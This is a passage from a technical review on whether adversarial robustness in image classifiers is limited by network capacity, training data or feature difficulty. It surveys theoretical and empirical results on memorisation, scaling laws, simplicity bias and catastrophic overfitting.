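The Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure for a classifier, since multiplying every score by ten makes the constant ten times larger without changing any prediction. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. One version of its result assumes isoperimetry and a finite family of classifiers, with $p$ the logarithm of their number. When $d$ is large and the classifier fits its training data better than any classifier in the family could fit the whole distribution, the average distance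 is at most of order $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$. Keeping the boundary far from typical inputs therefore also takes about $nd$ parameters.

Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness either. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on two simplified models of neural networks. One of them, in which only the last layer is trained, stays non-robust however many parameters it has.

The law also does not determine what a large network learns. To show that about $nd$ parameters can be enough, Bubeck and Sellke build a function with a smooth bump around each training example, as high as that example's label. The function is smooth and fits every label, but it outputs zero far from the training examples, so it has memorised the data without learning any feature that would help classify new images.

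### Memorisation in place of robust features

The same kind of memorisation can make adversarial training look successful. Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, start with a network of moderate size that is accurate on clean inputs but not robust. They assume that the two classes lie more than twice the attack budget apart, so that a robust classifier exists. They then define a second classifier by two rules:

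1. If the input lies within the budget of a training example, output that example's label.
2. Otherwise, output the original network's answer.

No attack within the budget can succeed on a training image, and clean accuracy stays high. New images usually fall outside the protected regions, so an attacker can fool the classifier on them as easily as before.

The network needs about $nd$ extra parameters, up to logarithmic factors, because it has to measure the distance to each of $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 3,072 pixel values, that is about $1.5 \times 10^8$ parameters, ignoring constants. Robustness on new inputs can require a far larger network. Li and Li proved that for some data distributions that meet all their assumptions, if a ReLU network's size is less than exponential in $d$, an attacker can fool it on at least a constant fraction of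 new inputs.

Adversarial training rewards robustness only on the training images. If a network is large enough to memorise them but too small to represent the robust features, it can lower the adversarial training loss only by memorising. It then keeps using brittle features on new images. The loss on attacked training images therefore has to stay high only if the network is also too small to memorise them, whereas the previous section suggested that a shortage of robust features would be enough to keep it high.

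The exponential bound is a worst-case result. Natural images may be much easier to classify robustly than the distributions used to prove it, and people's apparent robustness suggests that they are. Training might also never find the memorising classifier, even though it is a possible solution.

Li and Li therefore analysed adversarial training itself, using a two-layer convolutional network and artificial images. Each image consists of patches. One patch contains a signal of strength $\alpha$ that gives the label, and the others contain random noise. The attacker can change only the signal patch, and the budget $\delta$ is just below $\alpha$, so the attack removes almost all of the signal. Training goes through three stages:

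1. The network begins to learn the signal.
2. Learning of the signal stalls, because so little of it survives the attack.
3. The network memorises the noise in each training image, which the attack leaves alone, and the remaining loss disappears.

After training, the network classifies clean test images and attacked training images almost perfectly, but an attacker can fool it on at least about half of new images.

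In a simulation with 20 training images, the network had 98.5% clean test accuracy and 100% robust training accuracy, but only 17.5% robust test accuracy. The last figure somewhat overstates the network's weakness, because the attacker's budget equalled the signal strength. The attacker could therefore erase the signal completely, and no classifier could have exceeded 50% robust test accuracy.

In the theorem's setting, however, a single filter aligned with the signal is enough for robust classification. Its output is unaffected by the noise and keeps the correct sign under any allowed attack. The network is large enough to contain this filter but still memorises, so a lack of capacity can't be the reason it does so.

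### Robust solutions that training misses

Standard training can also miss a robust solution. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir explain this through the size of the weights. Once a two-layer ReLU network classifies every training example correctly, gradient flow on the logistic loss moves it toward the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1, though it may reach only a stationary point of this minimisation problem, not the best solution. Keeping the weights small in this way can make the network less robust.

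Their simplest example has $d$ training examples, each of length $\sqrt{d}$ along its own axis. Half are positive and half negative. Consider two networks that have one hidden unit per example and add the outputs of the positive units and subtract those of the negative ones:

| Network | Output of hidden unit j | Perturbation needed to flip an answer, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | $\max(0,\ 2x_j/\sqrt{d} - 1)$ | at least 50 |
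| Non-robust | $\max(0,\ x_j/\sqrt{d})$ | about 2.8 |

Both networks give every example a margin of exactly 1, but the non-robust one has smaller weights. In the robust network, an attacker must move an example 50 units along another axis before that axis's hidden unit switches on. In the non-robust network, all the other units are exactly at their thresholds. An attacker can fool it on a positive example by moving the example 0.04 along each of the 5,000 negative axes. Each negative unit then outputs 0.0004, but together they subtract 2 from the score, changing it from +1 to −1.

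Vardi and his co-authors proved that the same weakness appears at any width, and that a single perturbation, with its sign reversed for the other class, works on every training example. The proof requires the examples to be few and nearly perpendicular. For random points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, it covers only about $\sqrt{d}$ examples, but in their experiments the effect held for up to $d^{1.5}$. With $d$ examples, varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units hardly changed the size of the perturbation. These results are strong evidence against the capacity claim for such data, but random points have no features that carry over to new examples.

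Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, study data in which each class has one robust feature, which is strong but appears in only a few patches of an image, and one non-robust feature, which is weak but appears in many. For a cat, the robust feature might be its ears and the non-robust feature its fur texture. A two-layer network with one filter per class can fit the training data using either feature, so both solutions need the same capacity.

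Standard training finds the non-robust solution because the brittle feature grows faster. Let $A$ be a filter's weight on the robust feature, with strength $\alpha$ in each patch that contains it, and $B$ its weight on the non-robust feature, with strength $\beta$. Early in training, each step changes them by approximately

$$\Delta A \propto A^2 \sum \alpha^3 \qquad\qquad \Delta B \propto B^2 \sum \beta^3$$

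where each sum runs over the patches that contain the feature. In the paper's simulation, each image has one robust patch with $\alpha = 2$ and fifteen non-robust patches with $\beta = 1$, so the sums are 8 and 15. Since growth depends on the square of the current weight, this lead compounds. If both weights start equal and follow these equations in continuous time, $A$ has only about doubled by the time $B$ grows without limit. In practice, the loss is nearly zero soon after $B$ becomes large, and learning stops before the network has learned much of the robust feature.

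The outcome depends on the assumption that the brittle feature has the larger sum. If the robust patch had strength 3, its sum would be 27, and the robust feature would grow faster even under standard training.

Adversarial training changes which feature the network relies on most. At first the network learns the brittle feature as before, but the attack gets stronger as $B$ grows. The simulation's budget of 1.2 exceeds $\beta$, so the attack eventually cancels the brittle feature and $B$ stops growing. The attack leaves at least 0.8 of the robust feature's strength of 2, so $A$ keeps growing and overtakes $B$. Li and Li proved that the final network is also robust on new data. They also trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and tested them on images rebuilt from robust or non-robust features, much as Ilyas and colleagues had done. Networks given standard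 training mainly learned non-robust features, while adversarially trained networks learned more of the robust ones.

This proof shows that a network can switch to robust features and still fit the training data without getting larger. That would count against the shortage hypothesis, but a shortage cannot occur in this model because a single filter can represent each robust feature. The proof also covers only two-layer networks and one-step attacks. Real robust features may be much more complex, and work on simplicity bias addresses whether networks fail to learn them for that reason.

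In Li and Li's two analyses of adversarial training, one network memorises and the other learns robust features, although both can represent a robust solution. The main difference is how much of the robust feature remains after the attack. In the memorisation proof, an attack within the budget removes nearly all of the signal, while in the later analysis the robust feature is much stronger than the budget. The outcome in these models therefore depends more on task difficulty, as measured by the budget, than on network size.

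## What happens when network size is varied under adversarial training

Researchers can test the capacity claim by adversarially training networks of several sizes on the same data, as Mądry and colleagues did in 2017. Their smallest MNIST network had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a fully connected layer of 64 units. They made larger versions by repeatedly doubling the numbers of filters and units. For CIFAR-10, they compared a ResNet with a version ten times wider. They trained separate networks of each size on unchanged images, on images attacked with one FGSM step and on images attacked with PGD. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.3 for MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and by at most 8 out of 255 for CIFAR-10.

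### Small networks that learn nothing useful

Small networks could learn to classify accurately from unchanged images, but when trained against PGD they gave the same answer for every image. Larger networks did not collapse this way. Doubling the smallest MNIST network four times gives 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 units, the size Mądry and colleagues used for their main results. After PGD training, that network correctly classified 98.8% of clean test images and 89.3% of test images under the strongest attack they tried.

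One might expect a network without enough robust features to fall back on brittle ones, as the hypothesis says it does in standard training. Under adversarial training this doesn't pay. Take two classes and a network that outputs $w f(x)$, where $f$ is a single non-robust feature and $w$ is positive. Its worst-case margin on an image is $m = \inf_{\delta} w\, y f(x+\delta)$, and because $f$ is non-robust, the average of $m$ is below zero. The logistic loss is convex, so its average is at least its value at the average margin:

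$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log(1+e^{-m})\right] \ge \log\left(1+e^{-\mathbb{E}[m]}\right) > \log 2$$

A network that ignores the image and always outputs 0 has a loss of $\log 2$. Any weight on the brittle feature raises the loss above that, so a network without robust features does best by giving a constant answer. Combining brittle features doesn't change this, because a combination that survived an attack that reverses each feature alone would itself be a robust feature. The result holds on average over the data distribution, and therefore for new images. On the training images, a network can still lower its loss by memorising, but one with 2 and 4 filters has little capacity to do so.

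The collapse fits well with the capacity claim, which implies that a network with too few robust features will keep a high loss even on its training images. But PGD training may have missed a better setting of the weights. For example, a network that could robustly tell only the digit 1 from the other digits would have a lower loss than one that gives the same output for every image. Mądry and colleagues attribute the collapse to the network's small size. They also found that the adversarial loss kept falling as they widened the network, though a falling training loss could partly reflect memorisation.

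Training against FGSM at these budgets gave no robustness to PGD. The networks overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that a single step produces, and they also did badly on clean images. Comparing network sizes therefore depends on training against a strong enough attack.

### Effective capacity after adversarial training

Capacity matters well beyond tiny networks. Carletti and colleagues tested ImageNet networks that other researchers had adversarially trained with $\ell_2$ budgets. The test attack in the table uses 20 PGD steps and the same budget as the training attack.

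| Network | Clean accuracy, ε = 0.5 | Clean accuracy, ε = 5 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 | Robust accuracy, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 65.48% | 45.59% | 55.15% | 21.85% |
| ResNet-50 | 73.16% | 56.13% | 63.41% | 27.78% |
| Wide ResNet-50, double width | 75.11% | 60.94% | 65.85% | 30.61% |

Raising the perturbation budget from 0.5 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by almost 20 points for ResNet-18 and about 14 for the widest network. A trade-off caused by limited capacity should shrink as networks get larger, as this one does, while there would be no particular reason for it to shrink if it came from the data alone. However, even the widest network still loses a lot of accuracy.

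However, a trained network may use less capacity than its architecture provides. Each channel of a convolutional network produces a feature map, a grid of activations. Carletti and colleagues called a map densely active if at least 95% of its activations exceeded a threshold, and counted the maps that were densely active for every image in the dataset. Adversarially trained networks had more of these maps than standard networks, and in most cases the number rose with the training budget. A ReLU that is always on passes its input through unchanged, so these channels add little beyond linear functions. Carletti and colleagues concluded from this and from the duplicated channels described earlier that adversarial training reduces effective capacity and that the network comes to rely on simple features such as colour.

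The colour results are suggestive but small. On CIFAR-10 images reduced to their average colour, a standard ResNet-18 had 8.0% accuracy, below the 10% expected from guessing, while one trained with a budget of 2 had 17.6%. The second network had 64.4% accuracy on intact images, so it can't rely mostly on average colour. Coloured frames had a larger effect. On ImageNet, a frame five pixels thick covers less than 9% of the image, yet it lowered the accuracy of robust networks by more than twice as much as that of standard ones.

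Carletti and colleagues also found that the robust networks had unused capacity. They froze every layer of an adversarially trained network except the last, then retrained that layer on unchanged images. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a training budget of 3, clean accuracy rose from 59.3% to 67.7% and robust accuracy fell from 22.9% to 8.7%. The earlier layers evidently still computed brittle but predictive features that the original last layer had not used. One explanation they offer is that attacks early in training are too weak to be informative and may push the network irreversibly towards a poor solution.

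This does not fit well with a simple shortage of capacity, because a network that had run out of capacity would presumably not use it for features that its last layer ignores. But nobody has shown here that training could have replaced those features with robust ones. The duplicated channels are ambiguous too. Carletti and colleagues looked for them partly because engineers use redundancy to protect signals from noise, as in error-correcting codes. If robust networks do the same, each robust feature takes up several channels, so an architecture of a given size can hold fewer of them. The low count of effective channels would then support the capacity claim.

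### Scaling laws for robustness

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted one for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8 out of 255. They did 238 training runs in total. They fitted the law to WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters, trained on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images from generative models. They measured the images' varying quality with FID, a statistical distance between synthetic and real images that is 0 for a perfect match.

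For $N$ parameters and $D$ images, the fitted law is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

$L$ is the loss on test images, a mixture of clean and adversarial loss. Only a larger network reduces its first term, only more training images reduce the second, and neither changes the third. A separate linear fit predicts accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack as $1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$.

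The table applies these formulas to the study's best image generator, which has an FID of 1.65. The figures use the rounded constants, and the constant term is 0.561 in every row.

| Parameters | Images | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 10 million | 0.158 | 0.185 | 58.0% |
| 316 million | 10 million | 0.061 | 0.185 | 65.3% |
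| Unlimited | 10 million | 0 | 0.185 | 69.8% |
| 316 million | 100 million | 0.061 | 0.109 | 71.0% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 83.7% |

Making the network 53 times larger adds about 7 points. But the law predicts that with 10 million images, even an unlimited network would stay below 70%, and the network with 316 million parameters exceeds that limit when trained on ten times as many images. The law's second term could reflect either a lack of data or a lack of training, because the networks saw each image only once, so more images also meant more training steps.

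Bartoldson and colleagues used the law to work out how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and data. With good images, the two should grow at nearly the same rate, so 100 times as much computation calls for about 9 times as many parameters and 11 times as many images. The previous record holder, a WideResNet with 267 million parameters and 70.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, was too large for its compute. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% with the same training compute because it could process more images. The larger network's size was not harmful in itself. With very poor images, most of any extra compute should go into size, since more bad images add little.

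The study's best network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million samples. It reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. In April 2026, it was still first on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences.

RobustBench also allows a comparison of network sizes within one method. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal and colleagues trained three networks using 100 million synthetic images. From the smallest network to the largest, robust accuracy was 58.50%, 63.38% and 66.10%, while clean accuracy rose only from 87.35% to 88.74%. The much larger gain in robust accuracy is what one would expect if robust features require more capacity.

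With unlimited size and unlimited perfect images, the law predicts an accuracy ceiling of about 90%. That is a long extrapolation from measured accuracies in the low seventies, so Bartoldson and colleagues looked for separate evidence. Three members of their group classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network. Their average accuracy is 90.46% if we assume they would have classified all the others correctly. With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, the group counted 727 images as invalid, meaning that the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or turned it into something else, as when a horse comes to look like a dog.

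On such an image, an attack within the budget has removed the robust evidence, so neither a larger network nor more data can recover the label. The close match with the ceiling may be partly luck, because the sample of people was tiny and the attacks targeted the network rather than them. But some errors at this budget clearly don't come from limited network capacity. Scaling alone looks infeasible for fixing the rest, because Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ operations, compared with just over $10^{21}$ for their best run.

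### Too little data

If limited capacity were the main obstacle, networks should struggle to fit even their training images robustly. Prach and Lampert checked this in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) using 1-Lipschitz networks, which are built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. In these networks, a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can change the difference between two class scores by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$. If the correct class leads every other class by more than that, no perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ or less can change the prediction. The fraction of images with such a lead is the certified robust accuracy, a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

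Prach and Lampert trained a convolutional network and a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs (passes through the training set), without the usual random crops and flips. Both fitted the training images robustly. The fully connected network had almost perfect certified accuracy on them even for perturbations of length 1, about seven times the usual budget of 36/255. Both networks did much worse on test images at every budget. Prach and Lampert concluded that capacity is "not the current bottleneck".

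A robust fit on the training set is not quite enough for this conclusion, because the networks may have memorised the training images. Prach and Lampert acknowledge that their result shows the networks have enough capacity for the current amount of training data, but not that they have enough for the whole data distribution. They expect larger networks to help once the data grows by a few orders of magnitude.

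Their other experiments strengthen the conclusion. They trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and lengthened training in proportion, so a network given half as many images saw each one twice as often. Each doubling of the data raised certified test accuracy by about 5 points at the same total compute. The architecture stayed the same, so it must have had the capacity for a more robust classifier than the one it learned from the smaller subsets. Longer training on a fixed set helped much less. The experiments also separate the effect of more data from that of more training steps, which the scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues cannot do.

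The RobustBench ranking includes a similar pair, two WideResNets of identical depth and width from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020). The one trained without extra data has 57.14% robust accuracy, and the one trained with extra data has 65.87%.

The authors' caveat about larger datasets already applies to their own results. As they added generated images, up to a million, accuracy kept rising, but for 1-Lipschitz networks of fixed size the gains eventually shrank. They suggest that the lower quality of generated images may be part of the reason. Capacity and data may well alternate as the limiting factor, as the scaling law also implies, because each term matters more once the other has become small.

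Prach and Lampert prove that robustness sometimes requires a lot of data. They use a variant of Nakkiran's task in which an attacker can erase the one small coordinate that reveals the label. In their variant, the label is also an arbitrary function of the other coordinates, which are random values of +1 or −1, so a robust learner has to learn that function from examples.

For 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 large coordinates, which have about 4.2 million possible combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them. The labels of the remaining combinations are effectively random and independent, so no learner can average much more than 50.6% accuracy under attack. A perfectly robust classifier exists, but a larger network doesn't help find it, because the missing labels can't be inferred from the training data.

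No one expects real photographs to be as bad as this construction. To test whether CIFAR-10 has anything in common with it, Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then kept only some of the components and trained a standard network and a 1-Lipschitz network on the result.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Standard network, test accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, certified training accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, certified test accuracy |
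|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

The directions from 513 onwards contain only 2% of the variance, yet a standard network classifies 85% of test images correctly from them. They are useless for robust classification because a small perturbation can overwrite them. The first 16 directions are large enough to resist an attack, and without crops and flips a 1-Lipschitz network can robustly fit 97% of the training images from them alone, but it generalizes poorly to new images. In the third row, where the data has only these two kinds of direction, the gap between standard and robust learning is similar to the gap in the artificial task.

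The fourth row shows a limit of the analogy. With components 1 to 512, the 1-Lipschitz network does almost as well as on the full images, and the standard network reaches 91% accuracy. Real photographs therefore contain intermediate directions that are both fairly large and informative. The low-variance directions add only 3 points to the standard network's accuracy.

The data-shortage explanation competes with the capacity claim but is hard to separate from the difficulty claim. Prach and Lampert say that requiring robustness makes CIFAR-10 a harder task, and that it therefore needs more data. If "too hard to learn" means "takes more examples than the training set has", the data-shortage and difficulty explanations are largely the same. They differ if a network would not learn some robust features even with plenty of examples, for instance because it learns easier features first.

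### Size under standard training

The capacity claim was originally about ordinary training, where larger size seems to help less than it does under adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues found that widening a network trained only on unchanged images made it more robust to one-step attacks, especially at small perturbation budgets, but these attacks are weak. In a similar experiment in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019), widening a network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers improved its resistance to attacks transferred from other networks but not to the Carlini and Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to search for an adversarial example. The paper concludes that capacity cannot bring "real robustness".

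Comparisons between different architectures are harder to interpret. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports that, among networks that label every pixel of a street scene, attacks affected E-Net (1.5 MB of parameters) about as much as Dilated-Net (512.6 MB). But the two differ in much more than size. E-Net, for example, relies heavily on residual connections, which let signals skip layers. The paper warns against comparing the capacities of such different networks. In the work of Zhang, Sang and colleagues, larger fine-tuned ImageNet networks were only modestly less fragile than smaller ones.

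Changing the training objective has a far larger effect than changing the size, as with the ResNet-50 that Ilyas and colleagues trained both normally and adversarially. Prach and Lampert trained one 1-Lipschitz architecture twice on the same data, changing only one parameter in the loss. One setting gave 93.2% clean accuracy and 0.0% certified robust accuracy, while the other gave 76.8% and 61.7%. A network of that size can evidently learn many robust features that ordinary training does not use or outweighs with brittle ones. But no setting they tried did well on both measures, and they did not test whether a larger version of the network would.

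## Hard robust features and easy brittle ones

A network may be large enough to learn robust features and still not use them, because an easier feature already predicts the label. Testing this requires data in which researchers control how complex each feature is. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues built such datasets for *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple classifiers. One dataset used to study it has two classes and 50 coordinates, each of which determines the label by itself. Along the first coordinate, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold separates them. Along each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five bands, so a classifier needs four thresholds. A random rotation then mixes the coordinates.

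To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a coordinate's values among the examples, which breaks the coordinate's link with the label. They scored the result by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the score to 0.50, while shuffling all 49 banded coordinates left it at 1.00. A network with 2,000 hidden units likewise made no use of 249 banded coordinates.

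When Shah and colleagues removed the simple coordinate, networks trained on the same number of examples used the banded ones to reach 100% accuracy. The networks could therefore learn the banded features, even though these were harder to learn than the simple one. When the simple feature was available, learning it lowered the loss, which probably left little to drive further learning.

A second dataset casts some doubt on that explanation. Here the simple coordinate predicts the label correctly for only 95% of examples, while each of the others, now with seven bands, does so for all of them. A network with 200 hidden units still relied on the simple coordinate alone, even though some loss remained after it had learned to use it. The network reached 99.8% accuracy on the training examples and 94.9% on new ones, which suggests that it removed the remaining loss by memorising the examples that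 the simple coordinate got wrong.

These experiments test complexity more directly than robustness. Along a banded coordinate of the first dataset, every example is within 0.34 of the nearest boundary between the classes, while the average distance along the simple coordinate is 0.55, so a single banded coordinate is no more robust than the simple one. The networks missed a combination of many coordinates, which is robust because an attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget has to change many of them at once.

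A theorem in the same paper is closer to the hypothesis. It concerns networks with one hidden layer, trained on data with one simple coordinate, one coordinate with three bands, and many coordinates of pure noise. In $d$ dimensions, training gives the simple coordinate a weight roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the banded coordinate's. This happens even if the banded coordinate separates the classes by a much wider margin, and even in very wide networks.

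The bias also appears in images. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten digit above each photograph, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard architectures used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

Adversarial training did not remove the bias. On the artificial datasets, adversarially trained networks became somewhat more robust by combining several simple features, but they still did not use the complex ones. This is better evidence for the difficulty claim, because the training objective now rewarded the features that the networks did not use. But in Li and Li's model, where a single filter can represent either feature, adversarial training shifted the network to the robust one.

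### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training with PGD takes a lot of compute because the compute grows with the number of attack steps. Single-step adversarial training avoids most of that compute by attacking each image with one FGSM step, but it often works for several epochs and then fails abruptly. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, robustness to multi-step attacks falls to 0% within a few epochs while robustness to FGSM rises rapidly (*SORA*, 2026). Remedies include adding random noise to the attack, adjusting its step size and perturbing the weights layer by layer.

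Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, asked whether the collapse is a way for a network to do without complex robust features. They tried to cause it on purpose, by adding an easy feature to CIFAR-10:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y)$$

Here $v(y)$ is a fixed pattern of broad light and dark areas that perfectly identifies class $y$. Its entries are all +1 or −1, so it changes every pixel by $\beta$. Raising $\beta$ makes the pattern harder for an attacker to cancel, while the photograph underneath stays the same.

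They trained a ResNet-18 on these images with FGSM and measured robust accuracy with 50-step PGD, restarted ten times. With a budget of 6/255, ordinary CIFAR-10 does not produce a collapse. With the pattern added, the outcome depended on $\beta$:

| Pattern strength β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy with the patterns swapped between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | About as on ordinary CIFAR-10 | About as on ordinary CIFAR-10 | Unchanged |
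| 8/255 | About 100% | 0% | Drops after the collapse |
| 20/255 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Close to 0% |

The network doesn't use a weak pattern, and it relies entirely on a strong one, which is robust enough by itself. Training collapses only when the pattern is about as strong as the budget. A budget of 4/255 gave the same three outcomes. At 2/255 there was no collapse, and at 8/255 training collapsed for most values of $\beta$, as it does on unmodified CIFAR-10.

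A two-class calculation from the paper shows why the middle range is special. Let the pattern be $yu$, where $u$ has length 1, and suppose the photograph's component along $u$ lies between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$. A classifier that reads only the pattern computes $u \cdot \tilde{x} = u \cdot x + \beta y$. It is right on every clean image if $\beta > \gamma$, but it withstands every $\ell_2$ attack of size $\varepsilon$ only if $\beta \ge \varepsilon + \gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 3 and $\varepsilon$ is 6, for example, a pattern of strength 8 gives perfect clean accuracy, but an attack slightly larger than 5 can flip the answer on the worst image, so the network must also use something from the photograph to withstand every attack of size 6.

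A pattern of strength 8 isn't a non-robust feature in this example by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, because an attack of size 6 reduces its average contribution from 8 to 2, which is still positive. The title calls the injected features non-robust, but "mildly robust", a phrase that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also use, fits better when $\beta$ is above $\varepsilon$, because such a feature survives the attack on average but fails on too many images.

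### How the collapse happens

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested each network on images with the right patterns, swapped patterns and no patterns to see what it had learned. For $\beta = 8/255$ and $\varepsilon = 6/255$, standard training produced a network that used only the patterns. Its clean accuracy was excellent with the right patterns, close to zero with swapped patterns and no better than guessing with no patterns.

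PGD training produced a network that used both sources of information. FGSM training did too until it collapsed around epoch 8. After that, the network behaved much like the one from standard training, relying only on the pattern.

Growing curvature in the loss caused the sudden change. FGSM takes one large step, which is a strong attack when the loss is nearly linear around each image. As the networks learned to combine the pattern with the photograph, the loss became more curved under both FGSM and PGD training. PGD takes many small steps and can follow the curve, and with PGD training the curvature soon levelled off. With FGSM training it kept growing until it was 100 times as high, and FGSM then produced noise that no longer pointed towards the injected patterns. This made the training attack harmless, so training no longer penalised the network for relying on the pattern alone.

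The experiments include several controls:

- Interaction: Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed from each photograph everything that lay in the same directions as the patterns. The curvature stayed low and no combination of $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$ that they tried caused a collapse, since the network no longer needed to combine the two sources.
- Choice of pattern: random patterns of +1 and −1 also caused the collapse, so it doesn't depend on the broad light and dark shapes.
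- Data and attack: the effect appeared on CIFAR-100, SVHN, TinyImageNet and ImageNet-100. It also appeared with $\ell_2$ attacks at a budget of 1.5, though not at 1.
- Network size: a much wider network, WideResNet-28-10, collapsed too at a budget of 4/255.

The last control suggests that widening the network is not a reliable fix, although two architectures are too few to tell whether width changes the risk. On ImageNet-100, PGD failed to find adversarial examples after the collapse, but AutoAttack did.

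### Testing the shortcut explanation

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that catastrophic overfitting is a shortcut by which a network avoids learning complex robust features. Their measurements support a slightly different description, in which the FGSM-trained network learned useful features of the photographs and then lost them. Before the collapse, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activations recognised the original CIFAR-10 classes increasingly well, improving at about the same rate as with PGD training. Its accuracy fell only after the collapse, whereas the PGD-trained network, with the same architecture and data, kept improving.

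So the photograph's features were learnable at this budget, but they were harder to learn than the pattern, and training dropped them when the attack stopped working. This resembles the simplicity bias in Shah's datasets more than an inability to learn.

The paper includes a proof that a robust classifier sometimes has to combine an easy feature with a complex one. In the constructed task, the label depends on whether one coordinate is above a threshold. For some inputs, that coordinate is so close to the threshold that an attacker can push it across, but the parity of a hidden set of bits (whether an odd or even number of them are 1) also gives the label. For the remaining inputs, the coordinate is too far from the threshold for an attacker to push it across, but the parity gives the wrong label. A robust classifier therefore has to use the parity when the coordinate is near the threshold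 and the coordinate otherwise, which no linear classifier can do. The proof uses Gaussian elimination to find the right bits, so it doesn't establish that gradient descent would find them.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to test directly whether the same thing happens in real photographs, because that would require identifying the robust and non-robust features of a real dataset, which they consider equivalent to solving adversarial robustness. They still regard features as the most likely cause in general, partly because curvature also increases sharply when FGSM training collapses on unmodified CIFAR-10.

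They also removed fine detail from CIFAR-10 with a low-pass filter, which keeps only the broad, slowly varying parts of an image, and trained on the result:

| Images and budget | Clean accuracy, PGD training | Clean accuracy, FGSM training | Robust accuracy, PGD training | Robust accuracy, FGSM training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 8/255 | 80.9% | 85.6% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| Filtered, 8/255 | 80.3% | 81.1% | 49.7% | 47.0% |
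| Original, 16/255 | 68.0% | 76.3% | 29.2% | 0.0% |
| Filtered, 16/255 | 66.9% | 78.6% | 28.4% | 0.0% |

This is the best evidence from real images. At the smaller budget, filtering prevented the collapse and lowered the PGD-trained network's robust accuracy by less than one point. The fine detail it removed evidently held little robust information but was involved in the collapse. At 16/255, filtering didn't help. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conjecture that some of the remaining features are robust at the smaller budget but not at the larger one.

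Other papers explain catastrophic overfitting differently. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) traces it to a few abnormal training examples that appear before the collapse and on which the attack lowers the loss. Penalising the changes in these examples prevents the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a network responds to a planted trigger and makes little use of the rest of the image. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network almost completely loses features that several classes share.

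These accounts may describe different parts of one process. One would expect abnormal examples as the loss function becomes too curved for FGSM, and forgetting shared features fits with the network losing the photograph's features. The backdoor account differs more, because the trigger may come from the attack itself rather than from an easy feature of the natural data.

### The perturbation budget as a measure of difficulty

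Many studies make robust learning harder by raising the budget. In the table above, doubling it on the original images lowers the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy by 12.9 points and its robust accuracy by 21.4. A larger budget changes several things at once, so these drops don't by themselves show that the robust features became harder to learn.

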